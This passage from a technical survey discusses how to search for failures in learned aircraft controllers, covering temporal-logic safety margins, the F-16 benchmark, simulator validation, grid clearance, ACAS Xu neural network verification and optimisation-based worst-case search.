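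More complicated requirements follow the same pattern. Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, set out the rules for building a margin from the parts of a formula. The main ones, with "eventually" added, are these:

| Part of the formula | Its margin |
|---|---|
| $\alpha < c$ | $c - \alpha$ |
| not $\varphi$ | Minus the margin of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | The smaller of the two margins |
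| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | The larger of the two margins |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (always) | The smallest margin of $\varphi$ in the interval |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | The largest margin of $\varphi$ in the interval |

Suppose the applicant adds a rule that whenever the angle of attack exceeds 12 degrees, it must drop below 10 within three seconds. At each moment, then, the angle must either be no higher than 12 degrees or drop below 10 within the next three seconds. At the peak of the 12.4-degree flight, the first condition has a margin of −0.4. If the angle falls to 7 degrees over the next three seconds, the second has a margin of 3. The rule's margin is the larger of the two, 3, so the flight meets the rule at that moment.

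Taking the smaller of two margins can mislead when they have different units. Suppose the requirement also limits the load on the wings to 2.5 g, and a flight stays 2.6 degrees below one limit and 0.8 g below the other. The combined margin is 0.8, which suggests that the load is closer to its limit. But the angle is proportionally closer, since 2.6 degrees is 17% of its limit and 0.8 g is 32%. It would be better to divide each margin by its limit before comparing them.

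Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, use such a scaled margin for a network that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. Their basic requirement is that airspeed stay within 5% of the commanded speed for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second flight. They divide the speed error by the commanded speed, so the margin has no units and is at most 0.05.

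Their results also show why the average margin is a poor summary. In their hardest test, the network's average margin over 20 flights was slightly positive, at 0.006, although only 60% of the flights met the requirement. This kind of margin also doesn't measure how long a breach lasts, so a flight that touches 15.8 degrees for a tenth of a second has the same margin as one that stays there for ten seconds.

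### The F-16 simulation that researchers share

Many studies of search methods use the same simulated F-16, which makes their results easier to compare. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues published the model with open MATLAB and Python code in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (2018). *2019 ARCH.Category Report Falsification* (2019) includes it as a test problem, and So and Fan have reimplemented it as *jax-f16* in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing.

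The model has 16 state variables. Twelve describe the aircraft's motion: three each for position, orientation and rates of rotation, and one each for airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip. Another represents the lag between the throttle and engine power. The last three store the controller's accumulated past errors, which it uses to remove steady offsets. The aerodynamic forces come from tables of wind-tunnel measurements or, in an alternative version, from polynomials fitted to those tables.

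In the hardest problem, the aircraft is heading for the ground and an automatic system must prevent a crash. After a short delay, the system rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon. A conventional controller moves the control surfaces and a simple set of rules chooses the manoeuvre, so nothing in the original benchmark is learned. Researchers can replace part of the control system with a neural network, as Beirami and Islam did with the throttle.

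Yancosek and Baheri write the requirement as $\mathbf{G}_{[0,15]}(\text{altitude} > 0)$: the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. They vary five of the starting values:

- altitude, from 900 to 4,000 feet;
- speed, from 340 to 740 feet per second;
- roll, from about 36 to 51 degrees;
- pitch, from about −90 to −97 degrees, which is straight down or slightly past it;
- heading, from about 45 to 67 degrees.

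Some of these starting states lead to a crash whatever the controller does. At 740 feet per second and 5 g, an aircraft that pulls out of a vertical dive follows an arc with a radius of $740^2/(5 \times 32.2)$, or about 3,400 feet. Even at 9 g, the upper limit that Heidlauf and colleagues set for the aircraft, the radius is about 1,900 feet. An aircraft that starts in a vertical dive at 900 feet therefore cannot pull out in time. The benchmark is still useful for comparing how quickly different methods find failures, but a high failure count in this box is not a measure of the controller's quality.

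Heidlauf and colleagues simplified the model to keep it manageable. It does not model sensors or actuators, so the controller receives exact values and control surfaces reach their commanded positions at once. A search in this model therefore cannot find failures in which sensor lag makes the nose swing further on every cycle. The model also assumes a flat earth, with the ground at altitude zero everywhere.

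The controller also has a single set of gains, tuned for one steady flight condition. A better design would adjust the gains to speed and altitude, so some failures far from that condition may come from the simplified controller. The recovery logic is unrelated to the system that protects real F-16s. ethanjameslew makes no claim about the accuracy of *f16_flight_dynamics*, a C++ version of the model, and describes its purpose as testing autopilots and analysis methods.

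### Missing variables, narrow ranges and the wrong requirement

Even a correctly run search can be worthless if the applicant leaves out a relevant state, disturbance or type of failure. Beirami and Islam trained their throttle network under undisturbed conditions, where it met the requirement in all 20 test flights. It failed in 8 of 20 flights after they added noise, delays, a cap on the throttle, a sudden change in the commanded speed and a switch to the alternative aerodynamic model.

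The disturbances probably caused most of the failures, and a search without them would have found none. The requirement was tightened at the same time, from a 5% band to 2%, but that probably explains little of the drop. The average margin in undisturbed flight was 0.044 out of a possible 0.05, so the speed error was typically about 0.6%, well inside the narrower band.

Some missing variables are hard to anticipate. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, studies a missile that flies at more than 2,300 m/s. At such speeds, heat bends the airframe and control surfaces, and how much they bend depends on the heat they have absorbed since launch. Two missiles with the same speed, height and attitude can therefore respond differently to the same command, so a complete state description would have to include the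 heating history.

A simple error can make a range too narrow. Gaudet's table of starting conditions lists −5 degrees as both the minimum and the maximum initial angle of attack. The maximum should presumably be 5, as it is for sideslip in the next row. A search programmed directly from the table would test only one initial angle of attack, and the results would not reveal the mistake.

Ranges can also be too narrow because the aircraft's users operate it differently than its designers did. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, by van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), describes a network that steers a small aeroplane towards another drone. One input to an early version was the time since the engagement began. Engagements in training were short, but in flight tests the controller ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority on and off. The clock therefore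 ran far past any value reached in training, and the network behaved unpredictably. Van Hamersveld and colleagues removed the input. A search restricted to the engagement times used in training would have missed the problem.

A requirement may not cover every hazard. The commuter aeroplane's controller could respond to every gust by pushing the nose down and holding it there, which would keep the angle of attack low and the margin large but fly the aeroplane into the ground. The applicant would therefore need to add at least a limit on the loss of height. The F-16 requirement covers hitting the ground but not excessive load, so a recovery that clears the ground at 12 g would satisfy it. Heidlauf and colleagues therefore provide a separate requirement that keeps the load between −2 and 9 g, since more than that can damage the structure or make the pilot lose consciousness.

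### A simulator error that successful flights did not expose

Van Hamersveld and colleagues made a mistake in the simulator itself, and found it only after their flight tests had succeeded. The error concerned reference frames. An aircraft's velocity can be expressed in axes fixed to the ground or in axes that turn with the aircraft. In ground axes, acceleration is simply force divided by mass. In the aircraft's own axes, there is an extra term:

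$$\dot{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{ground}} = \frac{\mathbf{F}}{m}, \qquad \dot{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{body}} = \frac{\mathbf{F}}{m} - \boldsymbol{\omega} \times \mathbf{v},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is the aircraft's rate of rotation and each equation expresses the force $\mathbf{F}$ in its own axes. The extra term is not a force. It appears because the axes are turning. The training simulator mixed the two forms, so the term acted on the aircraft as if it were real.

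To fly a steady turn, an aircraft needs an acceleration of $\boldsymbol{\omega} \times \mathbf{v}$ towards the centre. The stray term cancelled exactly that amount, so the wings had to provide twice the acceleration, which made turning about twice as hard in the simulator as in reality.

The network flew well despite the errors in the simulator. It passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and intercepted a moving virtual target in four of eight. It succeeded in three of six engagements against a real aeroplane whose pilot tried to evade it. When the team corrected the simulator and ran the same network in it again, the network performed slightly worse, presumably because it had adapted to the faulty physics.

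Van Hamersveld and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the network is robust. For certification, it matters more that successful flights are weak evidence of a correct simulator. The error happened to make the task harder in simulation than in reality. An error in the opposite direction would have made turns too easy, and the network might have relied on turns that the real aircraft could not fly.

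A search in the same simulator would not have caught the mistake, because training and testing would have shared it. The search could instead have produced false failures, in which the simulated aircraft failed to complete turns that the real one could manage. A much simpler check would have been to simulate a spinning aircraft with all forces set to zero. It should keep moving in a straight line at constant speed, but the stray term makes its path curve.

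Flight tests exposed a different mismatch. The software on the early test aircraft sent data to the network 10 to 20 times a second, but in training the data had arrived 40 to 50 times a second. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say that matching the two rates was one of the keys to making the controller work outside the simulator.

### Checking a simulator against flight data

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with measurements from real flights. They first fly manoeuvres designed to reveal how the aircraft responds, ideally moving one control at a time. From the recordings they estimate the aerodynamic coefficients. For pitching, van Hamersveld and colleagues use the model

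$$C_m = C_{m_0} + C_{m_\alpha}\,\alpha + C_{m_q}\,\frac{q c}{2V} + C_{m_\delta}\,\delta_e ,$$

where $C_m$ is the pitching moment in dimensionless form, $q$ the pitch rate, $c$ the wing's chord, $V$ the airspeed and $\delta_e$ the elevator position. The coefficient $C_{m_\alpha}$ represents the tendency of the nose to return after a disturbance, and $C_{m_\delta}$ the effect of the elevator. They chose the values that minimised the squared error between the model and the measurements, separately for each of three flights:

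| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of angle of attack | Autopilot's estimate | Wind vane | Wind vane |
| Nose's tendency to return, $C_{m_\alpha}$ | −0.051 | −0.189 | −0.172 |
| Effect of elevator, $C_{m_\delta}$ | 0.154 | 0.365 | 0.291 |
| Quality of fit, pitching moment (1 is perfect) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Quality of fit, side force | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The returning tendency estimated from the first flight was less than a third of that from the other two, probably because the team had no direct measurement of the angle of attack. The autopilot was also stabilising the aircraft for most of that flight, which made the effects of the individual controls harder to separate. Even between the two better flights, estimates of the elevator's effect differ by a fifth. The side-force model explains almost none of the variation in side force.

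A fair test of a fitted model uses data that was not used to fit it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues took the coefficients from flight 3 and predicted the forces and moments over ten seconds of flight 2. The predictions followed the trend, but with sizeable errors. The errors in lift and drag did not look random. An error at one moment tended to persist into the next, which is a sign of missing physics. The team suspected that its simplified model of the propeller's thrust was the cause.

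They judged the result good enough for training because they also varied the aircraft's parameters at random by up to 30%, so that the network would learn to cope with errors. A search for failures can vary the parameters too. In some versions of the F-16 problem, Heidlauf and colleagues change the aerodynamic coefficients by 40% or more and shift the centre of gravity. But each uncertain coefficient adds a variable to the search, and somebody has to justify its range. Varying the coefficients also would not have corrected the frame error, which was a mistake in the equations.

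An assessor needs to know how much the simulator's errors could change the margin, and a quality-of-fit score does not measure this. For the commuter aeroplane, the applicant could fly gentle manoeuvres, feed the recorded conditions and control movements into the simulator, and compare the simulated and measured peak angles of attack. If the simulated peak is sometimes one degree too low, a simulated flight with a margin of 2.6 degrees still looks safe, but one with a margin of 0.6 degrees no longer counts as a pass.

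### At the edge of the envelope

This comparison requires flight data, and test pilots have good reasons to avoid the states that matter most. Van Hamersveld and colleagues set a limit of 25 degrees for the angle of attack, because that was near the highest angle in their measurement flights, and used penalties in training to keep the network away from it. They did not determine where their aircraft stalls, and in their model lift keeps rising with angle of attack. A simulated flight at 35 degrees would therefore have lift that the real wing had probably lost.

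A search makes this problem worse because the simulator is least reliable for the failure cases that the search is meant to find. The search looks for flights with small or negative margins, and for the commuter aeroplane those are the flights at high angles of attack. Suppose the applicant has flight data up to 13 degrees. The data cover the simulated flight that peaks at 12.4 degrees but not the one that peaks at 15.8, where the real aeroplane might stall at 14 degrees or never get past 13.5.

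Wind-tunnel measurements can extend the data to angles that would be dangerous to fly, and the F-16 model's tables come from such measurements. Those tables also cover a limited range, and Heidlauf and colleagues include limits on the variables to check that the model remains valid during a flight. An applicant could use such limits to sort simulated flights into passes, failures and flights that left the range of the data. If a flight left that range before breaking the requirement, its outcome is unknown, and counting it as a pass would hide the lack of data.

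## Enumerating operating states

Given a domain, a requirement and a simulator, the most direct way to look for failures is enumeration, which means testing the controller at every state in a finite list. Manufacturers have long used a version of this method on conventional control laws, and its known weaknesses there become more serious when the controller is learned.

### Clearance on a grid of flight conditions

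Before a new control law flies, the manufacturer has to show that it is safe across the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes in which the aircraft may operate. Engineers call this process clearance. *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, by Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, describes how European industry carried out clearance in the early 2000s. Engineers laid a grid of flight conditions over the envelope. They didn't know the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients exactly, and its centre of gravity moved, so at each grid point they set every uncertain parameter to its lowest or highest plausible value and tested all the combinations. If a combination broke a criterion, they restricted how pilots could fly the aircraft.

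Several research groups tested this process on a model of the Harrier, a jet that can hover. *Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*, by Lowenberg and Jones, describes the task in detail. It covered seven speeds, from 200 knots down to hover, and angles of attack from −4 to 16 degrees in steps of 2. Five parameters were uncertain: the centre of gravity, the aircraft's inertia in pitch, and three aerodynamic quantities. Setting each parameter to one of its two extremes gives 32 combinations, so the full grid has at most 7 × 11 × 32 = 2,464 cases. The main criterion was a stability margin, which measures how much stronger or later the controller's corrections could become before the aircraft went unstable.

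Airbus worked similarly, relying mainly on grids and random simulation, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a European research project on clearance. Airbus hoped the project would help it detect worst cases faster, or clear a continuous region instead of a finite set of points.

### What a grid can miss

Testing only the extremes of each parameter can miss the worst case, which may lie between them. Bates and colleagues checked for this with µ-analysis, which bounds the worst case over the whole range of every parameter in a linear model. In three of the seven flight conditions, the worst case was not at the extremes. At 110 knots, the grid's worst case had the inertia at its minimum and the centre of gravity at one end of its range. On a scale from −1 to 1, µ-analysis found a worse combination with the inertia at 0.09 and the centre of gravity at 0.14, both close to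 the middle. The centre of gravity was the second most influential of the five parameters, and the inertia was the third.

The grid had cleared the Harrier in all seven flight conditions, but Lowenberg and Jones found that the aircraft broke the stability criterion in three of them. At 130 knots, the grid cleared angles of attack from −0.4 to 16 degrees, while their method cleared only those from 4 degrees up. The grid missed these failures because of how it combined the three aerodynamic uncertainties. Several uncertainties are unlikely to be large at once, so the procedure reduces each one when more of them vary together. The grid always varied all three by these reduced amounts, but varying only one or two by larger amounts, with the rest at their nominal values, was almost always worse for stability.

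The worst case can also lie between two grid points, and a finer grid doesn't necessarily find it. An aircraft's structure can vibrate strongly in a very narrow band of frequencies. Bates and colleagues looked for such a peak at 50 frequencies and then at 100. The finer grid gave a lower, less accurate estimate because it did not include the original 50 frequencies, and all of its points happened to fall further from the peak than the closest of those 50. An optimisation program then found the true peak, far above both estimates, by adjusting the frequency. So an applicant who doubles the resolution and again gets a reassuring result has not shown that the grid is fine enough.

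The commuter aeroplane could have the same problem. Ten evenly spaced gust onsets between 0 and 25 seconds are about 2.8 seconds apart. If the nose swings up and down once every 2.8 seconds after a disturbed start, every gust on the grid arrives at the same point of the swing, and the grid misses the more dangerous gust that arrives half a swing later.

For conventional control laws, engineers have a partial answer. Lowenberg and Jones argue that uncertainties are unlikely to cause a violation far from the states in which the nominal aircraft is already weakest, unless the system changes abruptly, as when it switches control modes. They advise engineers to identify such changes beforehand, whichever method they use. The designers of a conventional control law can list its switches, but nobody can do the same for a ReLU network, whose response consists of many flat pieces joined at edges set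 by training. The response may steepen sharply in a small region for no reason that an engineer could have anticipated.

### The cost of each extra variable

Testing only the extremes of the commuter aeroplane's eight variables takes $2^8 = 256$ simulated flights. At 0.1 seconds a flight, that is 26 seconds on one processor. Testing ten values of each variable takes $10^8$, or 100 million, flights, which would take one processor about 116 days. A thousand processors would finish in under three hours, so this grid is feasible.

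Four more variables make enumeration impractical. Ten values for each of twelve variables take $10^{12}$ flights, or about 3,200 years on one processor and more than three years on a thousand. Realistic additions easily introduce that many variables. The jammed elevator half from the previous section adds a flag, a position and a time. Each of the 100 million flights without a jam then also needs 100 versions with a jam, one for each combination of position and time. With only this one fault and a gust of fixed shape, the total is about 10 billion flights, or 32 years on one processor.

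These grids are also coarse. Ten airspeeds between 70 and 130 m/s are 6.7 m/s apart, and doubling the number of values for each of the eight variables multiplies the number of flights by 256.

### When a finite check covers every state

A grid can establish something about the states between its points if there is a limit on how fast the margin changes. Let $h_i$ be the spacing of the grid in variable $i$, and suppose that the margin $\rho$ changes by at most $L_i$ for each unit of that variable. Every state $x$ in the domain is within half a spacing of some grid point $g$ in each variable, so

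$$\rho(x) \;\ge\; \rho(g) - \sum_i \frac{L_i h_i}{2}.$$

If the margin at every grid point is larger than the sum on the right, the simulated aeroplane meets the requirement everywhere in the domain.

Suppose the commuter aeroplane's margin changes by at most 0.3 degrees per m/s of airspeed. If the tested speeds are 6.7 m/s apart, the margin at an untested speed can be 1 degree lower than at the nearest tested one. If each of the other seven variables can also lower the margin by a degree, every flight on the grid needs a margin of more than 8 degrees to rule out failures between grid points. This is impossible because a flight that starts at an angle of attack of 8 degrees has a margin of at most 7. Reducing the total possible drop to 1 degree takes a grid eight times finer, with 73 values per variable. That grid has about $8 \times 10^{14}$ points, which one processor would need 2.6 million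 years to test.

The limits $L_i$ are also hard to obtain. The applicant can't estimate them from the largest change between neighbouring test flights, since the steepest slope may lie between those flights. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a ReLU network on its own has a bounded slope. In a closed loop, though, a crude bound compounds with each step. If the applicant can prove only that a difference between two flights grows by at most 1% per step, the bound allows it to grow by a factor of three million over the 1,500 steps of a 30-second flight. The real aeroplane probably damps out most differences, but the limits can't rely on that until someone proves it.

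No such limit exists for a controller that picks from a list of manoeuvres. A change in bearing too small to measure can switch its output from "turn left" to "turn right" and send the aircraft on a different path.

Another way to make a finite check sufficient is to change the controller so that it rounds its inputs before using them. It can then act on only a finite number of different inputs, and the applicant can check them all. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposed this for the ACAS Xu networks, where rounding fits the history of the system unusually well.

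### The ACAS Xu table and the networks that replaced it

ACAS Xu steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, the intruder, by issuing one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory.

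Its designers filled the table of scores by dynamic programming, after dividing each quantity into steps. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the update at the heart of this method:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The score $Q$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward $R$ plus the best score in the next state $s'$, averaged over the probabilities $T$ of reaching each such state and discounted by $\gamma$. The reward penalises collisions and needless alerts. The program recalculates the scores until they settle, and the aircraft then follows the advisory with the highest score.

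According to Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, the table holds five scores for each of 120 million states, or 600 million scores in all. These take up more than two gigabytes, which is too much for many certified flight computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the scores and found that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. The result was 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and together they take up a few megabytes.

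Verification researchers adopted these 45 networks as a standard test problem. Julian and Kochenderfer describe them as prototypes trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table, so the results below are not evidence that the fielded ACAS Xu has the same faults.

Most of the early work proved statements about a single output, for example that the network advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Jia and Rinard made such statements easy to check by rounding each input to the nearest value in the table. They couldn't get the original training data for regulatory reasons, so they trained their own networks on a similar open table. For one setting of the previous advisory and the vertical time, the five remaining inputs have 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations. Running all of them on one processor core took 0.38 seconds for a small network and 0.87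 seconds for a larger one. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds on several cores to check one statement about the larger network.

The aircraft still move continuously, so rounding the network's inputs doesn't make the closed loop finite. Two encounters that round to the same inputs can differ by hundreds of feet, and the difference can grow with each step. Showing that 860,672 advisories are correct therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft never collide.

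### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) extend the idea to the closed loop. They divide the whole space of encounters into cells and round the network's inputs to the same values throughout each cell. The network therefore gives the same advisory for every encounter in a cell, and all of them go through the same manoeuvre for the next second.

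That makes the motion easy to compute exactly. While an aircraft turns at a constant rate, its position and velocity after one second are a linear function of its position and velocity before. If $x$ lists the positions and velocities of both aircraft and $A_u$ describes their motion under advisory $u$, then

$$x_{t+1} = e^{A_u} x_t, \qquad x_t = e^{-A_u} x_{t+1}.$$

The second equation runs the encounter backwards, and it works for a whole set of encounters at once. Bak and Tran use it to start from the collisions:

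1. Collect all near mid-air collisions, meaning encounters in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. Divide them into cells.
2. For each cell, assume an advisory and compute the set of encounters that would have led there one second earlier.
3. Find all the rounding cells that this earlier set overlaps, and run the network on each. Keep only the parts in which it really gives the assumed advisory.
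4. Repeat from step 2 with the parts that remain.

If no earlier states remain, no encounter can lead to that collision. If the trail reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision. Starting from the collisions saves much work because the method never examines the many encounters in which the aircraft pass far apart.

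The analysis assumes that both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft carries out each advisory at once and exactly. These ideal conditions favour the system, so a failure found under them is hard to dismiss, since bad sensors or a slow pilot cannot have caused it. Real intruders turn, however, so a proof under the same assumptions gives less assurance.

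In their first attempt, Bak and Tran used cells of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Four position cells cover the collision circle. There are 11 speed ranges for the own aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories, and 2 vertical situations (the aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or closing vertically). The product is 1,267,200 cells.

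### The near-collisions, and a proof for fast aircraft

The program usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. This showed only that the rounded system is unsafe, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact inputs. The replays also ended in near-collisions.

In one of them, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the own aircraft is so slow that the two still pass within about 310 feet of each other nearly a minute later. A longer range might solve this. Another failure is more worrying because the two aircraft would have missed each other without the collision-avoidance system. A fast intruder approaches from behind while the own aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving clear of its path. The network then orders a right turn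 that takes the own aircraft back across that path, and the two pass about 250 feet apart.

A third case suggests a specific design flaw. The intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft, and its numerical bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

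Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so they next tried to prove safety for fast own aircraft. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using cells half as large in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They could not prove safety for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. In one encounter they found in that range, with the own aircraft at 964 feet per second, the original networks let the separation fall to 498.5 feet just as the two aircraft reached the same altitude, which is barely close enough to count as a near-collision.

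The proof holds only for the system with rounding, so it does not cover an aircraft that uses the original networks without rounding. The analysis also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on, each at 1,100 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,200 feet between checks. That is more than twice the width of the collision circle, so one aircraft could cross the circle without the analysis detecting it. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to the moments between checks, but they did not apply them.

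The comparison with random simulation used 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical situation, all with random starting states. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or one near-collision in about 21 million encounters, because the random starting state must also have the right timing. None of the near-collisions in these 150 million encounters involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, so a tester relying on them would have missed the failure at 964 feet per second.

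### Other closed-loop studies

Other researchers had reached more favourable results about these networks or similar ones, but each covered fewer conditions.

| Study | Networks | Speeds, own aircraft and intruder (ft/s) | Encounters covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | Smaller ones for HorizontalCAS, an open imitation of ACAS Xu | 200 and 185 | Full range of the imitation | Proved safe |
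| Clavière and colleagues | Prototype networks for equal altitude | 700 and 600 | Intruder first detected at 8,000 feet | Proved safe for 90.3% of starting states |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Prototype networks for equal altitude | Ten fixed pairs | Ten scenarios, each with a range of starting positions | Proved safe in all ten |
| Bak and Tran | All 45 prototype networks | 100 to 1,200 and 0 to 1,200 | Full range | Near-collisions found; rounded version proved safe for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 |

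The first three studies work forwards from a cell of starting states, computing a set that is sure to contain every state the aircraft can reach. This set is usually too large, so it can touch the collision circle even when the aircraft is safe. The 9.7% of starting states that Clavière and colleagues could not clear may therefore still be safe. Their computation started from 198,764 cells, split the difficult ones into smaller pieces, and took about 12 days. The hardest cases were intruders from the left or right, where they could clear only about 75% of the starting states. Unlike Bak and Tran, they covered every moment between advisories.

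Manzanas Lopez and colleagues represented sets more tightly and cleared all of their side-on scenarios. They present this as an improvement on the 75%, but the two results are not directly comparable because their intruders start more than 38,000 feet away, which leaves far more time to turn than 8,000 feet does. One of their two software tools took 172 seconds per scenario on average, and the other took about 39 hours.

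Those ten proofs alone do not show that the prototype is safe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warn that the scenarios do not cover the whole range of encounters. The own aircraft flies slower than 200 feet per second in only one scenario, and the intruder is also slow in that one. The first failures that Bak and Tran found combined a slow own aircraft with an intruder flying at about 1,100 feet per second, a combination that none of the ten scenarios includes.

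Bak and Tran also ran their method on the original, larger networks at the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. It proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. That is about two processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the 227 they give for the earlier HorizontalCAS proof. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks needed no rounding, however, and their method can allow for inexact turns, pilot delay and sensor error.

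### Is rounding a route to certification?

Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could be attractive for certification, because the network then behaves like a lookup table that is too big to store, computing each entry instead. This has advantages for an assessor. The number of inputs is finite and known, so it is possible to check every one. The size and structure of the network hardly matter, since the applicant only has to run it. Anyone can repeat the check with different software.

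Jia and Rinard point out that with a finite list of inputs, the applicant can also run all of them on the flight computer itself, or on an accurate simulation of it. This avoids relying on verifiers that reason about exact arithmetic, as many do, and whose verdicts can be wrong because a flight computer rounds the result of every calculation. Running every input would also do much to meet EASA's objective of showing that converting the model to flight software preserved its properties.

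How much rounding reduces performance depends on the controller. For ACAS Xu the loss should be small. The original table already used the nearest stored state when an encounter fell between stored states, and earlier simulations had found this acceptable. Rounding to the table's own grid leaves the network's output unchanged at every grid point, and Jia and Rinard found that it increased running time by only about 2%. Bak and Tran use cells based on a different grid. They expect rounding to reduce performance slightly but do not measure the loss for their cells, so an applicant would have to measure it.

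Rounding would do more harm to a controller that moves an elevator. Suppose the commuter aeroplane's controller rounds the pitch rate to the nearest half degree per second. It treats any rate below a quarter of a degree per second as zero, so the nose can drift until another rounded input changes and the elevator command jumps. The aeroplane may then oscillate gently between two neighbouring cells, a motion that the original controller would have damped. Finer rounding reduces the problem but increases the number of cells. For ACAS Xu, halving the cell width in both position coordinates, both speeds and the heading would multiply the number of cells by $2^5 = 32$, from 1.3 million to about 40 million.

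The backwards computation would also become harder. It is exact for ACAS Xu because two aircraft in steady flight follow simple equations. The commuter aeroplane's motion is nonlinear near the stall, so the applicant would have to replace the exact sets with larger ones guaranteed to contain them. Sensor noise adds more work, because a reading near the edge of a cell could fall on either side and the check would have to follow both possibilities.

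The number of inputs limits enumeration most. At the speed Jia and Rinard achieved with their small network, checking a controller with eight inputs and 50 values for each would take one processor core about 200 days, which is feasible on a large computer. With twelve inputs, it would take more than three million years. These estimates cover only checking single outputs, not simulating the aircraft's motion.

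Camera images are far too numerous to enumerate. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each either black or white, has $2^{1024}$ possible versions, or about $10^{308}$, and a useful landing camera has many more pixels and many shades. Hardly any of those pictures could come from a real runway, but no simple equation separates the ones that could from the rest, so the backwards method cannot work out which images the camera might have captured a second before the crash.

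## Searching for failure cases

Enumeration uses most of its flights to test states where the controller is not close to failing. A search uses the results of earlier flights to choose the next ones, so it can concentrate a small number of flights on the states with the smallest margins, but it cannot guarantee coverage of the whole domain. Engineers developed such searches for conventional control laws, and most of the methods also work for learned ones because they only need to run the closed loop and measure the margin.

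### Worst-case search in flight clearance

GARTEUR, through which several European countries coordinate aeronautical research, ran a project on new clearance techniques around 2000. Forssell and Hydén's *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms* continued that work by comparing a grid search with two optimisers on ADMIRE, a simulated fighter. ADMIRE's control law is meant to limit the angle of attack and the load on the airframe however the pilot moves the stick. In each 15-second run, the simulated pilot makes a fixed combination of stick movements that Saab had devised to test how easily its Gripen fighter departs from controlled flight. The search varies the Mach number, the altitude and the errors in the aircraft model to find the highest angle of attack or load factor.

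One optimiser was a genetic algorithm. It starts with random candidates, is more likely to keep those that are worse for the aircraft, and makes new candidates by mixing the values of two old ones or changing one at random. The other was simulated annealing, which moves from candidate to candidate in random steps. In its basic form, it always accepts a step to a case that is worse for the aircraft, and accepts a step to one that is better by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ falls during the search, so the search can leave a local worst case early on and settles later.

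The optimisers ran separately for each of the two quantities. The runs and times below are for the angle of attack.

| Variables | Method | Runs | Time | Highest angle of attack | Highest load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grid | 30 | 10 minutes | 22.5° | 8.1 |
| 2 | Genetic algorithm | 731 | 4.3 hours | 22.9° | 8.5 |
| 2 | Simulated annealing | 317 | 1.7 hours | 22.9° | 8.5 |
| 7 | Grid | 2,160 | 12 hours | 30.1° | 9.5 |
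| 7 | Genetic algorithm | 737 | 4.8 hours | 33.3° | 9.9 |
| 7 | Simulated annealing | 392 | 2.0 hours | 33.2° | 9.8 |
| 16 | Simulated annealing | 716 | 3.8 hours | 38.0° | 11.1 |

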